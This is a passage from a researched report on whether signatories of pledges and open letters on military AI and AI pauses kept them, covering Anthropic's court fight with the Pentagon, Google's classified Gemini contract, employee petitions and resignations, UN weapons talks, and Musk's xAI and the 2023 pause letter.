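Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the first one "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant, though it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

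The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers the risk of interference by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own contracts but may not enforce the wider measures that Lin blocked. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

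These events gave signatories at other companies an idea of how much business they could lose by refusing. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million and much of its trade with other military suppliers. The 2018 pledge has no exception for lost business, but its signatories made it when keeping it put little business at risk.

### What Google agreed to in April

In late April 2026 Google extended a Pentagon contract so that the military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had asked the company not to take on classified work. The Information reported the terms, citing a person familiar with the matter, and Google confirmed that there was an agreement.

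The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes a clause in the contract under which Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, or for domestic mass surveillance, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google cannot enforce this. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

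Two lawyers said the clause restricts little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that "should not" has no legal weight, so the Pentagon could use Gemini in such a weapon without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. If he is right, a weapon that meets the pledge's definition could also satisfy the contract.

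Google would also find it hard to know what the military was doing with its models, because the classified networks are not connected to the public internet. It agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, which makes its role more active than that of a company that only supplies a product. An engineer who signed the pledge and then loosened a filter so that Gemini would choose targets would break the pledge even on the narrow reading. Nobody has reported such a case, though little about classified work becomes public.

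A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements on classified networks with eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### The drone-swarm contest

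Google had turned down more direct weapons work two months earlier. On 11 February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let a commander steer a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, even though its entry had advanced. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google officially cited a lack of resources, while internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review.

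The withdrawal suggests that Google distinguished between selling access to a general model and building something for a particular weapon, which is close to the distinction made in the narrow reading. It is good evidence that the company had some limit in practice, but weaker evidence about whether signatories kept the pledge. Google entered the contest, so somebody there at first thought the work was acceptable. None of the accounts mentions a signatory who worked on the entry or pushed for the withdrawal. It's also unclear whether the finished system would have been a lethal autonomous weapon, because a person could have directed the swarm and approved each attack.

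### Elon Musk's companies

Musk signed the pledge in 2018, and two companies he leads have since made agreements with the Pentagon. His AI company xAI already had a classified agreement when Google signed in April. SpaceX was one of the eight companies in the May announcement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the eight as supporting the military "for all lawful use cases".

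Published accounts give less detail about xAI's terms than about Google's, so the two are hard to compare. The accounts of Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest do not name the other entrants, so they do not show whether SpaceX or xAI took part. Entering the contest would bring Musk closer to "participation" than selling a general-purpose model does, although it would still matter who approves each attack.

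Musk can decide whether his companies accept a contract, so their agreements largely count as his own actions. None of these accounts quotes him on how the agreements fit with his pledge.

### Alex Turner's argument

Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years and resigned in June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes a campaign that began over Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security and grew into an attempt to prevent the Pentagon contract. In a longer essay from July 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he argues that people who signed the pledge could not consistently stay at Google. He names Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Google DeepMind had also signed as an organisation.

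His argument has three premises:

- Google is trying to build the best AI in the world and supply it to a military that wants to use AI in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Google has signed away its ability to restrict how the military uses it.
- The signatories chose to stay and go on building that AI.

He concludes that this looks "a damn lot like" supporting the development of the weapons. He anticipates the reply that a contract that fails to prohibit a weapon doesn't actively support it, and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He thinks an honest signatory has three options: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, announce that they no longer hold to it and give their reasons, or quit.

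The reported terms of the contract support the second premise well. The first is more doubtful, since Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted weapons without human involvement. But The Decoder notes that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and The Next Web reports a budget request of $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. That money could pay for many systems that the pledge permits, such as unarmed drones or weapons that a person controls, so the request does not show how the Pentagon would use Gemini.

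The step from these premises to "support" is harder to defend. There is no public evidence that Gemini is part of a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself. If building a general model counts as support whenever somebody might put it in a weapon, a great many researchers have broken the pledge. A few weeks before it signed the contract, Google released another model, Gemma 4, for anyone to use, and an arms maker could use that as well.

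Turner could reasonably reply that Google was dealing with one known customer, which had just punished a competitor for insisting on a binding ban. A signatory who knows this and keeps improving the product is much more closely connected to the weapon than a researcher who openly publishes a paper. This seems to make the broad reading reasonable, but the narrow reading is reasonable too, and the drafters gave no definition that would decide between them.

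Google DeepMind is in a more awkward position than its staff, because its promise concerned its own business and it develops Gemini, the model the Pentagon gets. In its defence, its parent company signed the contract, and the DeepMind of 2018 was smaller and had not yet merged with Google's other main AI group. The merger makes it less clear whom the promise binds, but the organisation still has the name that appears on the list.

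Some of Turner's complaints go beyond the pledge. He thinks Dean had the leverage to stop the contract and did not use it. He also criticises Stuart Russell, a signatory who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" on stage at a conference, but the association he leads never issued the statement Turner had hoped for. The signatories asked governments for laws and promised to abstain themselves. They did not promise to prevent their employers from signing contracts or to speak out when a dispute arose, so not doing so didn't breach the pledge, though one can fairly be disappointed in them for it.

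### The replies

Hassabis has publicly explained his attitude to military work, but not the pledge. When an interviewer asked whether he had compromised on the condition, set when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that its technology would not be used for military purposes, he said no. He argued that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that one could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would win, so his company needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that Hassabis had recently co-written the announcement that removed the ban on weapons work from Google's AI principles.

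This explanation gives a reason to work with the military, but it does not show that the work is consistent with the 2018 pledge, which made no exception for autonomous weapons with large enough benefits. On the narrow reading of the pledge, Hassabis has nothing to reconcile, because as far as anyone knows he has not worked on such a weapon. On the broad reading, he has given reasons for renouncing the pledge without saying that he renounces it.

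Hassabis has also made a general case for staying close to Google's leadership. When a safety issue comes up, he told the writer of a book on DeepMind, someone at the table "can help to decide it". Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon contract and that it contains no binding concession to employees' concerns. Turner accepts that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they don't know what terms the Pentagon first proposed or what Google refused.

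Dean's record is more mixed than Turner's main argument implies. In March 2026 he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, in a personal capacity, while Google stayed silent. Turner respects him for this and believes that Google employees' signatures made Pentagon officials more hesitant about the company. Dean was defending a competitor's right to refuse the terms that Google later accepted. His signature is good evidence that he cared about the issue, but it does not show whether his work on Gemini supported autonomous weapons.

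On 5 August Dean left Google to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner then added a note to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, though he conceded that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. The press account he quotes attributes it to Dean and his colleagues wanting the fun and freedom of a startup. On the broad reading, Dean's motive doesn't matter, because leaving ended his work on Gemini. But leaving would not undo the three months or so he spent at Google after the contract.

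Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind on the same day. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* names Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly its chief technology officer, to lead the development of Gemini. This may reduce Hassabis's direct role in the work Turner objects to, but he is still at the company. Neither Turner's essay nor the press accounts of it contain a reply from Legg.

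Turner says he wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI and sent it to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. He says they let it languish until Google signed. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat* reports that a Google spokesperson responded by telling Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, but the response did not address the pledge.

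Outsiders can't check Turner's account of these private dealings, including a lunch with Dean whose details he withholds. He admits this, writing, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." His argument about the pledge depends very little on this account, because it rests on the list of signatories, the reported contract terms and the fact that the people he names stayed.

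Turner knew of one other person who had left Google over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over military contracts. These accounts do not identify either of them as a signatory of the 2018 pledge. Their choices show that resigning was a real option, though a hard one, and Turner had no new job when he left.

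His other two options would have been easier. He could have published a paragraph arguing for the narrow reading, or he could have renounced the pledge. He would have had to renounce it publicly, since the Institute's page has a form for adding a name but describes no way to remove one. The signatories never promised to report on their conduct, so their silence does not itself breach the pledge. Still, the organisers used their names to persuade others, and a reader who relied on those names could reasonably ask what the promise now means.

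| Signatory | Relevant conduct | Breach on the narrow reading? | Breach on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Develops Gemini, which Google supplies for any lawful government purpose | None established | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Led Google DeepMind when Google signed; now its chairman | None established | Yes |
| Shane Legg | Stayed in a senior post after Google signed | None established | Yes |
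| Jeff Dean | Backed Anthropic's lawsuit; co-led Gemini until August 2026 | None established | Yes, from April to August |
| Elon Musk | Leads xAI and SpaceX, which have agreements with the Pentagon | None established | Yes, if their terms resemble Google's |
| Clearpath Robotics, Toby Walsh, Alex Sobel | No reported link to the contracts | None established | None established |

The verdict on the first five is therefore *disputed*. For the last three, nothing in the public record contradicts the promise, but that does not prove they kept it.

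### The treaty talks

The signatories made their promise when there were no laws against these weapons, so it might lapse if states adopted some. States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. Around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

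Instead the states agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on an October UN resolution in which 163 countries had called for negotiations.

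Tegmark was less patient, saying in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Campaigners say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already used in a few places, but not yet widely.

The new instrument is due by 2028 and may not be binding, so signatories cannot yet argue that governments have made the pledge unnecessary.

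## What have employees' letters against military work achieved?

In 2018 Google employees persuaded the company to give up a military contract and publish limits on its weapons work, but those limits lasted only until February 2025. Staff at Google and OpenAI tried a similar approach in 2026, but both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon for classified work. These letters were petitions, unlike the 2018 weapons pledge, so signatories who stayed at their company after it refused did not break a promise.

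### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to detect and analyse objects in drone video. Many Google employees did not want their work to help the military choose targets. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, about 4,000 of them signed an internal petition and at least 12 resigned over the contract, which was worth a few million dollars.

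Google's management at first resisted employees' objections to a Pentagon contract. Some employees resigned, as Fortune reported on 14 May 2018 in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), management changed its mind after these resignations, as the revolt grew. Google let the contract expire in March 2019.

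The Pentagon continued Maven. The Next Web reports that the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft. Several companies may have taken parts of it. The employees changed who did the work, which is a real success if the aim is to take no part in it, but a small one if the aim is to prevent it.

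They also won a published policy. Google's 2018 AI principles had a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner credits the principles with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

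The words "principal purpose" allowed Google to do a good deal of military business. A cloud service's main purpose is to store and process data, so Google could sell one to an army without breaking the rule. In December 2022, while the principles were still in force, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* describes a May 2024 letter in which 200 workers, about 5% of Google DeepMind's staff, urged the company to drop its military contracts. On 4 February 2025, Google instead removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

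The limits had lasted between six and seven years. Google adopted them under pressure from its staff, but it could revise them without asking anyone, and by 2025 the pressure was much weaker. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that gave all its personnel access to Google's Gemini model, and in March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified office tasks. It was still unclear whether Google would also allow classified use.

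### Four appeals in 2026

"We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in late February, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms. Its signatories, employees of Google and OpenAI, urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". They thought the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and a joint letter was a sensible response. The organisers worked for neither company but verified that every signatory worked for one of them.

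Published counts of the signatures range from just over 200 to almost 1,000 because the list stayed open to new signatures. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 in total on 27 February, and Engadget soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The Next Web later reported roughly 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, which matches Nolan's "nearly 900" of 10 March. The "almost a thousand" in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* seems to be a later count of the same list.

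Google staff also sent an internal petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking that Google adopt Anthropic's two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported more than 100 signatures. Turner, who wrote the petition, says about 250 people signed within a day or two, so the lower figure is probably an early count.

On 9 March more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) accepts that the government may choose its contracts and drop those it dislikes, but calls the supply-chain label "way too big of an overreach". He expected little harm to his career, and asked what the point of career capital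 was "if you never spend it on things you believe in". Anthropic has since won in one court and lost in another, and neither ruling shows how much the brief mattered.

The letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, followed on 27 April. NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reported more than 560 signatories, roughly two-fifths from DeepMind and a similar share from the cloud division. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

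These signatories asked for more than Anthropic had. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, since otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The organisers told AFP that Google had proposed contract language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They thought this language would be unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that the signatories also wanted Google to disclose its current military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

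### What the companies did

Google signed within hours of receiving the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Its managers had been negotiating since at least March, so they had probably decided to sign before the letter arrived.

OpenAI had signed its agreement with the Pentagon two months earlier. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees on 27 February that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic, and it announced the agreement later that day. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics there since November 2024, resigned over the agreement. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

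Customers also boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This is the closest thing to a concession in 2026, but the letter was one of several pressures on him, so it is unclear how much it contributed. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance that Google's lacked, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

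| | Google, 2018 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Leave Project Maven | Refuse all classified work |
| Signatories | About 4,000 | More than 600 at delivery; around 1,000 a week later, according to one researcher |
| Resignations | At least 12 | Three named people, and some others |
| Value of the contract | A few million dollars | No reported figure; Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million |
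| What management did | Let the contract expire and published limits | Signed the contract |
| How long the result lasted | Until February 2025 for the limits | No concession on the main request |

### Why the method worked once

Employees had less bargaining power in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened it, and that companies now hope AI may replace some engineers. She also said Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. Fewer people may therefore have signed the letter partly because few heard of it in time, so the smaller number of signatures is weak evidence that staff cared less.

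Turner, by contrast, thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought ten such people might have enough leverage, or perhaps Dean alone, so he addressed his petition to Dean. Nobody of Dean's standing is known to have threatened to leave before Google signed, so his theory was not tested in 2026.

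Much more money was also at stake in 2026 than with Maven. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that employees' leverage had always been indirect: they pointed out a problem and made a disputed project too costly to keep. A few thousand angry employees could easily cost Google more than Maven's few million dollars. The 2026 contract gave access to a far larger market, which The Next Web put at tens of billions of dollars. But if Turner is right about the $10 billion bid, money can't be the whole explanation. Dropping a bid is easier than giving up a contract, since the company may not have won it, but Google still gave up the chance of a very large sum.

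In 2026 the government also punished companies that refused, as its treatment of Anthropic showed. In January the Pentagon had given its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. Google also faced government antitrust cases, as Turner pointed out in a memo predicting that the company would give in. By contrast, accounts of Maven describe no comparable threat to Google for leaving the project.

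Competitors' willingness to sign only partly explains why Google signed, because other companies were also willing to do the work in 2018 and took over Maven when Google left. This time, OpenAI and xAI signed before Google did, so refusing would have made Google an exception alongside Anthropic, which the government was already punishing. By early May 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms, which let Google argue that it was doing nothing unusual.

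Secrecy probably mattered a great deal. The Maven protesters could point to a particular programme and its purpose. Gemini is a general model running on networks that Google cannot see into, so an engineer who improves it cannot know whether the improvement helps someone write a budget or choose a target. Two months before signing, Google had pulled out of the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. The labour market and the government's attitude were much the same in both cases, but the contest had an obvious military use. This suggests that objections still influence decisions inside Google when the use is visible. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because a company can skip a prize contest without much fear of punishment, and Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of resources.

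### Were Pentagon officials still wary of Google?

The 2018 revolt may have had an effect that outlasted the principles. In a passage Turner quotes, the New York Times reported on 18 March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after employee protests. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the discussions. A former official said the staff court brief had revived the concern and that some in the administration feared Google "could bow out again".

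The sources are anonymous, but they agree with each other and describe a reasonable worry for any customer. Turner goes further and says the negotiations ran into difficulty partly because of the brief. He helped recruit signatories for it, so he has some stake in believing that it worked.

If officials were wary of Google, they still reached an agreement with it less than six weeks after the Times article. Any wariness may even have hurt the employees' cause, because a supplier known for backing out has a reason to accept stricter terms to prove itself reliable. Google did agree to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, a term that Bullock did not find in the published part of OpenAI's contract. But no published evidence connects that term with the events of 2018, and Google may have accepted it for other reasons.

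### Google's defence of the work

After the deal, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. A spokesperson quoted in Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'* said that the company supports government agencies on classified and unclassified projects, and that both parties to the deal agree the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance. Hassabis has made the broader argument since 2025 that democracies are in a contest over AI and companies like Google should help them.

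That is a serious argument for some military work, and many of Google's critics accept part of it. Irpan supports firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but makes an exception for shooting down a missile already in flight when people could not react in time. Turner's proposal would have let Google supply the military for uses such as missile defence.

It answers the April letter less well, because the signatories had complained that nobody at Google would be able to see how the military used Gemini on classified networks, and an agreement about what the system is "intended for" does not let anyone check. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the contract.

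### What signatories did after the refusal

Most signatories seem to have stayed, though a third of those who signed the April letter are anonymous and nobody can trace them. Turner, who had signed the April letter, left in June. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned the same month, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" and that his decision had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

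Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London who joined in 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient, also signed in April. Biddle reports that she staged a "personal sick-out" the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday to stop work. She also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She resigned in October and urged colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human". That month the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

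Dean's exit in August coincided with those of several other prominent researchers, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Nothing public links Dean's exit to the contract.

Resignation was rare in both episodes. The twelve people who resigned in 2018 equal 0.3% of the 4,000 who signed that year. Turner and Liguori equal about 0.3% of the 600 who signed in April 2026, although the true number of resignations is probably higher because few people announce why they leave. The timing differed more clearly than the rate. In 2018 people resigned while management was still deciding. The known resignations at Google in 2026 all came after the company had signed, when leaving could express disapproval but was much less likely to change the decision.

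None of the 2026 letters seems to have warned that the signatories would leave. "We Will Not Be Divided" states only what they hope their leaders will do. The closest thing to a commitment is in the April letter, whose signatories feel that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility to highlight and prevent its most unethical and dangerous uses" (quoted in Financial Express, *‘We call on you, Sundar’*, 2026). The letter highlighted the danger, but the signatories did not say how they would prevent it if Pichai refused, so he had no stated consequence to weigh. In November 2023, by contrast, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

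Union members at Google DeepMind in Britain voted in May 2026 to seek union recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the Communication Workers Union, 98% of its voting members there backed the bid, which would cover around 1,000 people. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The members wanted Google to restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. That right would let engineers keep a personal promise about weapons without resigning.

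This time they said they would begin a formal legal process if Google did not recognise the unions or agree to mediation within ten working days. The wider campaign also included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that it had "always valued constructive dialogue with employees".

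## What did the signatories of the 2023 pause letter do next?

No AI laboratory is known to have stopped training its models because of the pause letter of March 2023. Most signatories had no such training to stop, since only a few companies could build the models it covered. Elon Musk has drawn the most criticism, because he had registered a new AI company 13 days before the date on the letter. The letter contains no promises by its signatories, so he didn't break one, but the usual defence of people who call for a collective pause applies less well to him than to the others.

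### What the signatories asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

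This request addressed only "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A professor, or a company with smaller models, could continue every project and still comply. Even a large laboratory might have been unsure whether a particular model counted, because the letter did not define a model's power exactly, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, but did not set a threshold.

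The Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that someone agreed with every sentence.

The list of signatories was unreliable at first. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added false names before the Institute had a good way to check them. The Institute then improved its checks and said that everyone at the top of the list was genuine. It counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and more than 30,000 by September. Some accounts from that spring give over 50,000, perhaps because they include names the Institute had not verified.

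Many critics thought a pause could not work. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, called it a "terrible idea" and said that only governments could enforce it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement two months later, objected that the research would simply happen in China. The Institute responded to worries about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, two academic critics of the industry, complained instead that the letter fed the hype about AI. Narayanan thought this would make it harder to deal with harms already occurring.

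### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The others could answer one of two online questionnaires.

When they signed, almost none of the participants had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. They were more divided about whether they wanted one. Peter Reiner, a professor who works on neuroethics, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, who has done research on programming tools, did not think any system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. But quite a few participants doubted that a pause was the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director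 at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

They signed anyway because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Every participant thought AI was developing too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cover to companies that wanted to be more careful. Others mostly wanted regulators to notice, and Perilli thought nothing else would have drawn as much attention from them and the media. Relatively few signatories worried about a looming threat to humanity, according to a Wired article quoted by MIT News. The signatories' main concerns were more immediate problems, such as misinformation, job losses and the power of a few companies.

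The study was a course project without peer review, and about three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution. People who had doubts about the letter may have been more or less willing than others to explain themselves, and the study cannot show which. It is still useful evidence about the charge of hypocrisy, because someone who signed to attract regulators' attention and then went back to work did not act inconsistently.

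The students finished their study within about two months of the letter, so it can't show what anyone did later. No one seems to have systematically tracked the roughly 30,000 signatories since, so the evidence on their later conduct comes from a few prominent people, who are not a representative sample.

### What consistency would have required

What a signatory could do about the request depended on their job:

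| Group | Examples | What acting consistently would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Elon Musk; Emad Mostaque of Stability AI | Not training a model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, at least if the other companies also stopped |
| Laboratory employees | Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all of DeepMind | Supporting a pause at work, and complying with one if their employer agreed |
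| Academics | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Moshe Vardi | Very little, since most had no such model |
| Campaigners | Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn | Continuing to press companies and governments |

### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk registered X.AI on 9 March 2023, with himself as sole director, according to a Nevada filing described in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The pause letter is dated 22 March and reached the press on 29 March. The filing came to light in April, as eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported. By then Musk had also bought thousands of powerful processors and hired engineers, according to the Khaleej Times. A copy of the Institute's list of signatories made on 5 May still describes him as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter" and does not mention X.AI.

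Musk launched the company publicly as xAI in July, about four months into the proposed pause. Its website said that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, would advise it. Fortune (2023) described this as a sign of Musk's concerns about AI, which he had expressed for years. In 2017 he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea".

Musk's company xAI released its first model, Grok, in November. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* conceded that this was technically compatible with the letter, since seven months had passed and Grok was, by xAI's own account, not more powerful than GPT-4. Musk's engineers were probably working on Grok during the proposed six-month pause, but the signatories had not asked anyone to stop training weaker models, and they wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general".

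At a conference in Paris in June 2023, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but signed because he wanted to put his view on the record. His doubts are poor evidence that he was insincere, since nearly everyone in Struckman and Kupiec's study had similarly low expectations.

Musk gave the second explanation in court in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage. According to that account, he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but according to the Nevada filing, he incorporated it first.

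Musk was right that the letter did not bind him. However, Savitt had asked about disclosure, and a person can have a duty to disclose a financial interest even when signing a letter that does not bind them.

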